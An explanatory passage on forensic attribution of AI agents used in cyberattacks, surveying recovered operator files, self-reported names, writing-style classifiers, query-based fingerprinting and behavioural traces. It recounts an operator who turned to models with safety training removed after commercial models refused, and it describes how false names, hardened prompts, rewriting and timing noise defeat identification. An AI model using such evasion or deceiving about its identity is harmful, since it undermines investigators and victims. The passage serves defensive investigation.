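An operator's own files can show what happened between the harness and the model, which network traces rarely do. A configuration file may name the model and the address of the server that runs it. Saved transcripts may contain the system prompt, the model's replies and the commands that the harness carried out. If investigators find the model's weights, they can compute a cryptographic hash of the file and compare it with hashes of public releases. An exact match identifies the checkpoint, but a copy with even one number changed would not match.

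In November 2026 the cybersecurity company Acronis published its analysis of an unusually full set of recovered files. Its report, *BOSSAI*, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), his server at first looked like a badly configured development system. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, his command history, credentials and data from victims.

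The conversations changed the account of which models were responsible. Commercial models had helped build the infrastructure, but they repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and several asked the operator to prove he had legal authority. Acronis found that he then turned to "abliterated" models, whose safety training had been removed, on his own hardware. Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, reports that nine of the 12 agents were active in the period Acronis examined and that the modified models sometimes invented findings or missed targets.

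If investigators had recovered only a bill from a commercial AI company, they could easily have blamed that company's model for attacks it had refused to carry out. The company might still be worth contacting, because its logs could contain the refused requests and the operator's payment details. For the local models, there would be no host to contact except the operator himself.

The agents in BOSSAI did not communicate directly. The Hacker News reports that the attacker pasted one agent's output into another by hand. A finding in one agent's transcript may therefore have come from a different model, so an investigator has to trace it back to the conversation where it first appeared.

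Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, published *CARLIY0S* on 21 October 2026. The report describes attacks on Latin American banks and payment providers by a group that included members of CyberCartel. The group built its system on PentAGI, a harness for automated hacking, and used models from several companies (Kimi, Claude and Grok) at different stages. It set up four roles based on Claude to weigh attack options and debate targets, with one of them making the final decision. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports more than 400 financial targets.

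Straiker had the group's scripts, its model configurations and a snapshot of its database of stolen credentials. The database held 4,493 records, which Straiker says the group collected with five "Grok miners". The configurations are good evidence of how the group designed the system, but an investigator would also need a transcript or log of the specific step to show that Claude chose a particular bank or that Grok collected a particular password. The bank's logs might not help much, since PentAGI's tools could send similar requests whichever model had chosen them. Naming one model for the whole operation would be wrong, so it is more useful to list which model did what.

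A model's name in a configuration file records what the operator asked for, but software between the harness and the model can send the request somewhere else. The security company Zenity describes attackers who connect their agents to model servers that other people have left open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has no built-in authentication on its default port. The attacker's request includes the agent's system prompt and tool definitions, so the server's owner may have a record of the whole agent. The owner's address and hardware, however, wrongly suggest that the owner was involved in the attack.

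API keys, the secret codes that give software access to a model, create a similar problem. The company that issued a key can identify the account it belongs to, but the account holder may be a victim of theft. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims, and the CARLIY0S database also contained stolen keys. Microsoft (2026) reports attacks on AI gateways, which are servers that pass requests on to models. Some gateways issue their own "virtual" keys. The model's provider may not recognise such a key, so the investigator would have to ask whoever runs the gateway.

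The harness doesn't identify the model either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code, so leftover Claude Code files show only that someone used Anthropic's harness. The operator's language is evidence about the people involved, but it doesn't identify the model. OODAloop, a technology news site, reports that the company Dream found strong evidence of simplified Chinese in an attack on government agencies, probably in Taiwan, but did not name a group. The security company Hunt.io notes in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) that another Chinese-speaking operator had used both Claude Code and DeepSeek.

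Files can also be old, incomplete or planted. The best check is to compare them with records the operator didn't control. If a transcript shows a command at 14:03:10 and the victim's server logged the matching request a second later, the transcript very probably describes the attack. A configuration file with no matching activity might be left over from an experiment.

### Names, comments and self-reports

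Agents often leave a name in an account, a code comment or a message, but someone may have chosen it to mislead. Even a name that wasn't meant to mislead may refer to the harness rather than the model. Claude Code, for example, has by default told the model to credit Claude as co-author when it saves changes to code, and a different model in the same harness could follow that instruction. An unusual name is more useful for linking accounts, since two accounts with the same odd spelling may well share an operator.

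If the agent still responds, an investigator can ask which model it is, but the answer can be wrong. A language model has no internal label to look up, so it produces a likely answer from its training and its prompt. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of the 27 models it examined (about 26%) were confused about their identity or origin. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek-V3 had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers in one test.

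DeepSeek-V3 answered "ChatGPT" 5/8 of the time. If a genuine OpenAI model always gave that answer, a single "ChatGPT" would be only about 1.6 times as probable from the OpenAI model as from DeepSeek-V3, which is very weak evidence. Both tests are two years old, and developers can train newer models to give the right name, so an investigator would have to measure the rate again for the current candidates.

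One cause of these errors is the training data. The web contains many conversations in which a model says that OpenAI made it, and a new model can learn to repeat the phrase. A developer may also deliberately train a model on another model's answers. However, Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying. A wrong name can suggest a hypothesis about a model's lineage, but that hypothesis needs separate testing.

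The system prompt can override whatever name the model learned. A company may tell its customer-service agent to call itself Anna and never mention the model's supplier. An attacker can supply a false name in the same way. The persona is sent with each request, as in the cases Zenity describes, so the same persona can be used with several models. A derivative model may keep its parent's name or learn a new one during fine-tuning.

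If investigators can reach the model without the operator's system prompt, they should repeatedly ask it to identify itself, in fresh conversations and several languages, and count how often it gives each name. If the name changes when the prompt is removed, the prompt was supplying it. Consistent answers are stronger evidence than a single reply, but a model trained to give the wrong name will also answer consistently.

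| Signal | What it can identify | How easily someone can fake it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The network that sent the request | Hard to forge, easy to hide behind a relay | Anyone can find the network; only the network knows its customer |
| Published address range | A hosted product | Hard | Anyone with the list from that date |
| User-agent string | The product or browser it names | Very easily | The website, by comparing it with other signals |
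| TLS fingerprint | The browser or connection software | Fairly easily, by using the same software | A website that recorded the connection |
| Browser fingerprint | The harness and its machine | With effort; partial disguises often show | A website with a suitable script |
| Configuration file | The model the operator meant to use | Easily | Whoever holds the files, with help from the host |
| API key | An account at a host or gateway | Hard to invent, but thieves can use a real one | The company that issued it |
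| Saved transcript | The model and harness behind particular actions | Possible, but hard to match to victims' logs | Investigator, victim and host together |
| Name, comment or self-report | A model or product to test for | Very easily | Nobody, from the claim alone |

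## Identifying a model from its text

An operator can give an agent a false name with one line in its system prompt. Changing how the model writes is harder, because its characteristic words, punctuation and layout recur across its messages. Unlike watermarks, these patterns are unplanned, and investigators can compare them with samples from known models.

A closed-set classifier would assign even a person's email to one of its candidate models, so it is worth running an AI-text detector first. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 9,687 English documents written by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none of them as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts that a model had written from scratch.

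### Why models write differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Models that learned from different text or different feedback assign different probabilities, so over a few hundred words they differ in which phrases they use often. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used "according to" and "based on".

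Much of the difference between models' text seems to come from post-training, in which a developer teaches a text-predicting model to answer questions and follow instructions. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart four models of similar size: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The classifiers were 87.3% accurate on text from the models before post-training and 96.3% accurate on text from after it. When they saw only the layout, such as headings, bold text and lists, their accuracy was 38.5% before and 77.7% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The models answered different prompts before and after post-training, so post-training may not explain the whole gap.

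Training on the same data makes models write more alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A close match in style may therefore mean only that two developers used similar data.

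The effect of tokenisation, the way a model divides text into tokens, is harder to isolate. Model families have different vocabularies, and some contain "glitch tokens", which were rare in training and which a model may handle strangely. Early ChatGPT models, for example, had trouble repeating "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) suggested using glitch tokens to identify models but left them out of their own tool because they weren't sure how reliable the method would be. The method also requires a live agent, so it can't identify the model behind a saved message.

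### Training a classifier

An investigator starts by sending the same prompts to every candidate model and labelling each answer with the model that wrote it. Software then turns each answer into numbers, called features. A common method, TF-IDF, counts words or short runs of characters and gives less weight to those that appear in most texts. Other features describe style, such as average sentence length or commas per hundred words. Training then finds a weight for each feature for each candidate.

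To score an unknown text, the classifier adds up the weighted features to get a score sₖ for each candidate k. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k | text) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities add up to 100% even when a fourth model wrote the text.

Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and kept 1,000 from each model for testing. Logistic regression on single words and word pairs identified the correct model 85.5% of the time. A fine-tuned language model, which learns its own features, reached 97.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy improved little beyond about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words of English. Many agents leave their victims less text than that,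 in which case their actions may be more informative than their text.

Those five models are now old, but the method still works when the test texts resemble the training texts. Ko and colleagues applied it to texts of 90 to 220 words from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, and it identified the family 99.6% of the time.

### What survives rewriting

To find out which features mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat systems' answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

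| Change to the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation, layout and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Everything except layout removed | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Much of the information that identifies a model is in its word choice, since a classifier's accuracy stays near 89% when the words are shuffled. Word choice can't be the only source, because the classifier still does well on translated text, where every word has been replaced. Models also differ in what they include. For example, GPT-4o tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points. Summarizing the text removes much of that detail.

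These results may not hold in a real investigation, because each classifier was trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of rewriting, by the same model, that it was tested on. An investigator usually has a classifier trained on original text and doesn't know whether someone rewrote the message or what they used to do it. An operator can also rewrite text specifically to mislead a classifier. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports that high accuracy on unmodified text does not guarantee a correct attribution after such an attack.

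Sun and colleagues did not test the effect of editing by people. In a related study, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 96.5% of documents that were entirely a model's work, but in 81.2% of those where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose. If mixed authorship makes a model's involvement harder to detect, it probably also makes the specific model harder to identify.

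### Questioning a live agent

When an agent still responds, an investigator can choose questions that bring out the differences between models. LLMmap, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, was an early and influential way of doing this. They looked for queries q with two properties:

- E[d(v(q), v′(q))] is large: different model versions v and v′ give very different answers.
- E[d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q)))] is small: one version gives similar answers in different set-ups s and s′, which include the system prompt and sampling settings.

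Here d is a distance between two answers and E is an average over versions or set-ups. The researchers gathered about 50 promising queries and used a step-by-step search to choose eight that worked well together. Some are questions about the model's training. Others are harmful requests, which help because the wording of a refusal varies between models and changes little with the system prompt. "Who created you?" was also useful, even though the answers were often false. Phi-3-mini's answer named GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium's correctly named Phi, which helped to tell the two models apart.

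LLMmap converts each query and answer into a list of numbers and passes all eight pairs to a small neural network. In tests on 42 model versions, using system prompts absent from its training data, the network identified the right version 95.3% of the time. Three queries were enough for 90% accuracy. It most often confused Llama-3-70B with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

A second form of LLMmap compares the target with a database of stored fingerprints, so users can add a model without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models the network had trained on and 81% for those added later. A separate test for models missing from the database was right about 82% of the time.

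### System prompts, tools and filters

LLMmap did much worse in later, more realistic tests. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran 12 models under 18 system prompts, including some of more than 2,000 characters for jobs such as coding help and medical advice. With 27 candidates, LLMmap ranked the right model first only 36.6% of the time. This is probably best compared with its earlier 81%, since most of the candidates were newer than the tool. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when the database included fingerprints taken under the other system prompts and the candidates were limited to the 12 models tested.

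Input filters also blocked LLMmap's queries. One common security filter stopped three of the eight queries and another stopped four, because those queries looked like attempts to manipulate the model. A filter for irrelevant questions blocked 133 of 144 combinations of query and service.

AdaptPrint, the method that Li, Zhang and Meng propose instead, asks questions that suit the service. For a medical assistant, another model might write a question about weighing several symptoms. AdaptPrint then makes three comparisons:

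1. It puts the same question to every candidate and compares the answers.
2. It gives each candidate the beginning of the target's answer and compares how they continue it.
3. It asks the target and the candidates a follow-up question about that answer.

AdaptPrint compares two answers by combining their similarity of meaning with the share of short phrases they have in common. It ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time with three starting questions and 56% to 66% of the time with one, depending on the question. It can also return "none of these" when the two best candidates' scores are too close. A stricter cut-off rejects more unknown models but discards more correct identifications. The method assumes that the same model answers throughout, which may be false for a service that routes requests to different models.

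Siposova (2026), in *From Lab to Wild*, tested LLMmap on three agents with tools: a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant. Each agent ran on 13 models in turn, which gave 39 trials per set-up. The test comes from Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, but its results are consistent with those of Li, Zhang and Meng.

| Set-up | Exact model right | At least the family or developer right |
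|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary agent with tools | 51.3% | 87.2% |
| Agent told to answer only in German | 38.5% | 59.0% |
| Agent with a hardened system prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% |

The drop from the first row to the second is only four trials and could be chance. The effect of the hardened prompt is much clearer, though that prompt combined several measures, telling the model not to identify itself, to follow a rigid format and to call a tool every turn. LLMmap's correct answers had visibly better confidence scores than its wrong ones in the first two set-ups, but not in German or with the hardened prompt, so in those cases an investigator could not have used the scores to pick out the correct answers.

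When an agent uses tools, its reply may also contain text from a web page, a database or a template. An investigator should remove whatever the model did not write before scoring the rest.

### Identifying a model from ordinary conversation

Strange questions can also alert someone watching the agent. White and colleagues avoided them by having a small Qwen model, the "detective", hold ordinary conversations with each target. The targets used six models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers combined these models with 40 system prompts and 70 topics, from refund requests to persuading a friend to join a hiking trip, and collected 240,000 transcripts.

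Their fairly simple classifier used TF-IDF counts of words and characters, along with about 30 measures of style, such as the rates of different punctuation marks, the variety of vocabulary and the spread of sentence lengths. It reached 98% accuracy with only a few turns of conversation. It mistook GPT-OSS-20B for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, in only 5% of cases.

The conditions were favourable, however. White and colleagues split one collection of conversations into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested attribution on the fifth. They held back whole system prompts only for the linking test, so the 98% was probably measured on conversations under prompts that the classifier had already seen. All the targets also used the same temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the same limit on reply length. None of the six was a frontier model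 in 2026.

Identifying the system prompt from a list was much harder. With 20 candidate prompts, the best accuracy was 63% for GPT-4o-mini and 21% for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 5% for guessing. With only two candidates, the classifier could distinguish a prompt from its summary nearly 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell whether two agents with similar instructions share a prompt.

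### Linking conversations

To link conversations, White and colleagues trained a language model to read two together and judge whether they came from the same agent. They trained it on conversations from 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. Each pair shared a topic and a base model, so the trained model had to detect the effect of the system prompt. The AUROC was 0.77 from one pair of conversations, 0.87 from the combined votes of ten, and 0.94 from fifty. Counting the words two conversations had in common gave only 0.59.

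The results held up fairly well when conditions changed. AUROC was 0.75 on three base models absent from training. New topics, a different detective or the removal of punctuation lowered AUROC by less than 0.03. Having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every reply lowered it by 0.10, but ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. Shortening the conversation had a larger effect in one experiment, where AUROC fell from 0.87 with three turns to 0.69 with only the first.

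Anyone using the method will need to choose their own threshold. One of White and colleagues' tables gives a hit rate of 36.7% at a false positive rate of 9.5% for a single pair, but another gives 46.5% at 5.0%. Loosening the threshold cannot lower the hit rate on the same data, so the two tables must rest on different calculations.

For the test on real airline chatbots, the detective held 50 conversations with each of the five in August 2026. The researchers removed the airlines' names, randomised destinations and flight details, and dropped the first turn so that the program couldn't just recognise the airline. The AUROC was 0.867 with one pair and 0.927 with fifty. This test may be easier than the laboratory one, since different airlines probably use different models and templates as well as different prompts. The 1,800 test pairs reused the same 250 conversations, so they provide less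 evidence than 1,800 independent pairs would.

The scam test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. It compared 471 pairs from the same scammer with 471 pairs from different scammers. The AUROC was 0.96, but many scammers had sent the same message to several victims. Removing the repeated messages lowered it to 0.81, although the paper's list of contributions gives 0.87. Repeated messages are still good evidence in a real case, and an investigator can find them with a text search. The labels identify accounts rather than models, and some scammers may have been people working from a script.

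### New versions and unfamiliar models

A classifier can become outdated when a developer releases a new version of a model. Ko and colleagues took four versions from each of five model families, trained classifiers on the oldest, and tested them on the other three. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% on familiar versions to 72.0% on the newer ones. Accuracy was 95.0% when only the subject matter and system prompt changed, and 65.3% when the version changed too.

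Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, handles new versions better. It adapts one open-weight model to imitate each family, then measures the probability each imitation assigns to every token in the unknown text. For each token, it divides a family's probability by each rival's and caps the result at 1. If the Claude imitation gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the GPT imitation gives it 0.1, GPT's ratio is 0.5 and Claude's is capped at 1 instead of 2. The cap prevents a few unusual words from deciding the answer. ATLAS was 84.3% accurate on new versions, and 74.3% accurate when the subject matter and system prompt changed too.

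Frontier models can now often name the developer of the model that wrote a text, without any special training. Desai and colleagues gave them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, one at a time and with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is a much higher success rate than in Siposova's test in May, in which an AI agent questioned the targets and identified the exact model in 7.7% of ordinary set-ups, although naming a developer from a finished text is an easier task.

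For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually misidentified Moonshot's Kimi K3 as Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models as GPT, perhaps because Moonshot and Alibaba had trained their models on Claude and GPT outputs. If Kimi K3's texts are labeled "Claude" more than half the time, a real Claude text is less than twice as likely to get that label. An investigator could easily need to tell the two apart, since the group behind CARLIY0S used both Claude and Kimi.

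### What a 98% result supports

Suppose White and colleagues' classifier labels a scam bot's messages "GPT-OSS-120B". That makes GPT-OSS-120B the best match among the six candidates. The classifier was correct 98% of the time in tests on similar conversations, but the probability that GPT-OSS-120B wrote these messages may not be 98%, because it also depends on which other models the scammer could have used and how common each one is.

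The strength of the evidence depends on which other model might have written the text. Text from GPT-OSS-20B received the answer "GPT-OSS-120B" 5% of the time, so that answer is only about 20 times (0.98/0.05) as probable if GPT-OSS-120B wrote the text as if GPT-OSS-20B did. If the 2% of errors had been spread evenly over the five wrong answers, the ratio would be 245 (0.98/0.004) against each of the other five models.

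For a model outside the six, the ratio could be close to 1. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Even if it recognised every real ChatGPT answer, it would be only 1.2 times as likely to label a ChatGPT text "ChatGPT" as to give a Grok text that label.

To make a stronger claim, an investigator would need new samples from every plausible model, including recent versions and derivatives, in the same language as the evidence and from similar tasks and prompts. The investigator could also mix texts of known origin and similar length in with the evidence to measure how often the classifier errs in those conditions. Even a correct identification would not reveal the host, because GPT-OSS-120B has open weights and would produce much the same text wherever it ran.

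## Identifying a model from its actions

An agent that shops online, repairs code or searches a network may leave thousands of clicks, commands and tool calls but only a few sentences, which is often too little text for a text classifier. But models also differ in how they carry out a task. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, had three models fix the same small bug in the OpenCode harness. DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 also looked at related code, ran the tests and wrote explanations between the steps.

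### From a trace to a prediction

A trace of actions is a list of events with times. Suppose a page loads and an agent clicks on the search box after 6 seconds, presses Enter at 9 seconds, clicks on a result at 19 seconds and scrolls at 23 seconds. Features of this trace include the time to the first action (6 seconds), the average gap between events (5.7 seconds) and the number of scrolls per click (0.5). For a coding agent, the features might include how often it runs a test straight after an edit, which tool it uses to search for files, and how many times it retries a failed command.

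A classifier learns from these numbers the way a text classifier learns from word counts. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 41 features and got their best results from XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average gap between clicks is longer than eight seconds.

### What a website can record

Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, with two sets of tasks on each site. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, and a script in the page passively logged clicks, scrolls, keypresses and page changes.

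The paper's headline figure of 96% F1 is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The average over all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%. Grouping the models into ten families raised the average by only a point or two on most tasks, so an investigator can't assume that a wrong answer is at least in the right family.

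A shorter list of candidates helps much more. With two candidates, F1 was about 0.97, and it fell steadily as the number of candidates grew. If recovered files or billing records rule out most candidates, the same trace becomes more useful.

The length of the trace also matters. The researchers trained a classifier on complete traces and then showed it only the first part of each test trace:

| Events seen | Average F1 | Models with F1 of at least 0.5, out of 14 |
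|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13 |
| Complete trace | 0.75 | 13.8 |

The last column is an average over the four sets of tasks. Each keypress counts as an event, so an agent can reach 100 events by typing a few long searches. A visit with only a few clicks usually isn't enough to identify the model.

Collecting the full set of traces took about three days and $2,890 in fees for commercial models, while retraining the classifier took about three seconds. About a third of the training traces, or roughly 50 per model on the larger sets of tasks, was enough to reach nearly the best accuracy.

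### Timing and choice of action

Timing features contributed most to these predictions, especially the variation in the gaps between events, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. But timing depends partly on the computers that run the model, so a classifier might be recognising those computers rather than the model.

To check this, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open-weight models under vLLM and SGLang, two programs that load a model and handle requests to it. Guessing at random among the three models would give an F1 of about 0.33.

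| Features | Trained on both programs | Trained on one, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 0.93–0.94 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Actions only | 0.71–0.74 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Both | 0.94–0.97 | 0.83–0.84 |

Identification from timing drops by roughly 10 points when the serving program changes, while identification from the choice of actions drops by less than one. Timing still identifies the model better in this test, but the researchers did not vary the graphics processors or the location of the servers. A busy host or a slow relay could also change the timing further. When the host is unknown, an investigator should probably train one classifier on actions alone and check whether it agrees with the full classifier.

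Changes to an agent's timing or instructions can also mislead a classifier, whether or not the operator intends it. Random delays between actions sharply reduced accuracy. In a test with four models, instructions that prescribed a standard way of browsing lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. In both cases, retraining on traces made under the new conditions restored most or all of the accuracy, but an investigator can do this only after working out what the operator changed.

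### Models missing from the training data

Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and tested whether its traces could be recognised as unfamiliar. The AUROC was above 0.60 for most of the omitted models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84 on one set of tasks. An AUROC of 0.60 is too low to support an accusation, because a trace from a known model looks more unfamiliar than one from the omitted model four times in ten.

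Seed-2.0-Lite was easy to identify in the closed set, where the classifier had examples of its behaviour and could learn what separates it from the most similar model. Its below-chance scores probably arise because, without those examples, the classifier confidently assigns Seed's traces to that similar model.

Detection works better when the investigator can set the tasks. Wang and colleagues' method, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One pair tests whether the agent checks its work without being told to. In another pair, the first test run fails with a temporary error in one version. In the third, one of the supplied tests contradicts the instructions. LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 numbers and compares them with the numbers from stored runs of known models.

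The candidates were 24 fairly recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In three open-source coding harnesses, LIDAR identified the right model 91.4% (OpenCode), 98.9% (OpenHands) and 96.3% (mini-swe-agent) of the time. LLMmap, which relies on text, was right 45% to 57% of the time in the same harnesses.

For the open-set test, the researchers kept 16 models as known candidates and tested LIDAR on four others from the same families. Averaged over OpenCode and OpenHands, LIDAR correctly named a known model 73.3% of the time and mistook an unknown model for a known one 13.3% of the time. On average, then, LIDAR is at least 5.5 times (73.3/13.3) as likely to name a particular model when that model is running as when an unknown one is. A stricter threshold raised the ratio to about 24, with known models correctly named 58.8% of the time and unknown ones accepted 2.5% of the time.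 The 2.5% is a rough estimate because the test included only four unknown models. LIDAR also had an advantage over the browser study because its detector had trained on examples from another four models outside the candidate list.

### The habits of coding agents

An investigator who has only old logs can't set new tasks, but can compare how agents worked on past ones. Oderinwale (2026) did this in *Agent trajectories as programs*, using public records of ten agents fixing real software bugs. Oderinwale reduced each run to a sequence of basic actions, such as reading a file, editing or running a test, then merged pairs that often occur together into longer units, much as a tokeniser builds common words out of letters.

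A classifier using these units identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, versus about 11% by guessing. Some habits were easy to see. In 60% of Claude 4's pairs of consecutive actions, it read one file and then another, five times the baseline rate. GPT-4o was more likely than most agents to edit the code right after running a test.

Results varied widely between agents. The classifier almost perfectly recognised the three of the ten agents that had a harness to themselves. But GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared the SWE-agent harness, had F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. The overall accuracy therefore partly measures how well the classifier recognises harnesses. The models are also old, with none newer than Claude 4.

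*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 of 97.2% for identifying the agent behind 33,580 proposed code changes from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The result has the same limitation because these are products, and a match to Cursor could mean the model was Composer 2, Claude or GPT.

To measure how similar two agents are, Oderinwale uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

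JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p and q are the shares of each action in the two agents' work, and H is entropy, which measures how varied the actions are. The result is 0 when the agents' shares are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. An agent that only reads files and one that splits its actions evenly between reading and testing would be 0.31 apart.

| Comparison | Divergence |
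|---|---|
| A model and another trained on its runs | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model trained on Claude's recorded runs, behaved most alike. An investigator who had never heard of SWE-agent-LM-32B could easily mistake its work for Claude's. An investigator with examples of both can tell them apart, and SWE-agent-LM-32B was one of the easiest agents to recognise. Models released at around the same time also tended to behave alike.

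The first and third rows are each based on only one pair. Claude 3.5 is the only model that appears in two harnesses, and one of them, Agentless, makes every model follow a nearly fixed routine of 13 steps. A model's habits might change less between two harnesses that are more flexible.

### Repairs after failed tool calls

Tools often require their input in a strict format, and agents differ in what they do after a tool rejects a call. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provokes such failures on purpose by asking the agent to copy an awkward string, perhaps with an invisible character in it, exactly into a tool call. Models divide the string into tokens differently, and some then produce a malformed call. The harness returns the error message and the agent tries again.

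The first error helps to separate model families, because each has its own tokeniser. It can't separate Llama-3-8B from Llama-3-70B, which share one. The repairs can. In one example, the smaller model kept cutting the string short and failing again, while the larger one rewrote the difficult character in a form that the tool accepted. AgentTrace scores a sequence of repairs r₁, r₂, … after a first outcome E as:

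P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

It estimates these probabilities in advance for each candidate model, then combines the evidence from several strings. Suppose model A rewrites the character after 60% of errors and model B after 20%. One rewrite is three times as probable from A as from B, and rewrites on three separate strings are 27 times as probable.

The impersonation test used GPT-4o and five open-weight models with instructions to claim that they were GPT-4o. AgentTrace identified the true model 96.0% of the time. A classifier based on writing style was right only 29.6% of the time, since it recognised the real GPT-4o but usually missed the impostors. Accuracy depended on the number of strings:

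| Strings tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 86.5% |
| 10 | 92.8% |
| 50 | 96.0% |

Accuracy from the first outcome alone was 66.8% overall and no better than chance within a family. With the repairs, it was 93% for the two Llama models and 97% for the two Qwen models. The order of the repairs also mattered, since counting them but ignoring their order gave 77.0%.

All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may rarely make these mistakes, which would leave few repairs to compare. Some harnesses also correct the format before the call reaches the tool. The method also requires a live agent and access to its tool calls and the error messages it receives. The company running an application can usually see these, but the victim of an attack can't.

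### Agents that attack a server

A victim sees only what reaches its own machines. In a study called Trace, Ediga and Chattopadhyay identified the model family from the shell commands an attacking agent ran. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trace was right in 98% of sessions, but with only seven models, each from a different family, in a single scenario.

Their own method uses honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to attract attackers. A decoy offers fake credentials but first requires the agent to give its model's name and write a few short work records, such as a risk assessment. The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack task. On two decoys, the writing alone was enough to identify the right model 45% and 54% of the time, compared with about 7% by guessing.

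Identifying agents by the names they gave was more accurate, at 88% and 90%, although many agents first gave a false name. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore kept a list of retired models and other common false names, and accepted the first name not on it. Using an agent's writing when it gave no acceptable name raised accuracy to 91% and 92%.

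When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. Both writing figures are higher than the earlier 54% on the same decoy, probably because this test had fewer models and one kind of task, which the stored examples already covered. If an agent might be lying, an investigator should therefore score its writing even when it has given a plausible name.

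Pasquini and colleagues also built a decoy that identifies the harness. Some harnesses hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, each in its own way. If the agent later tries to log in with a shortened password, the password's form can show which harness shortened it. Other clues are how long the harness waits for a slow command and whether it runs several tool calls at once. These clues identified the right harness among four in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of its apparent habits could be the model's.

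### What survives a change of conditions

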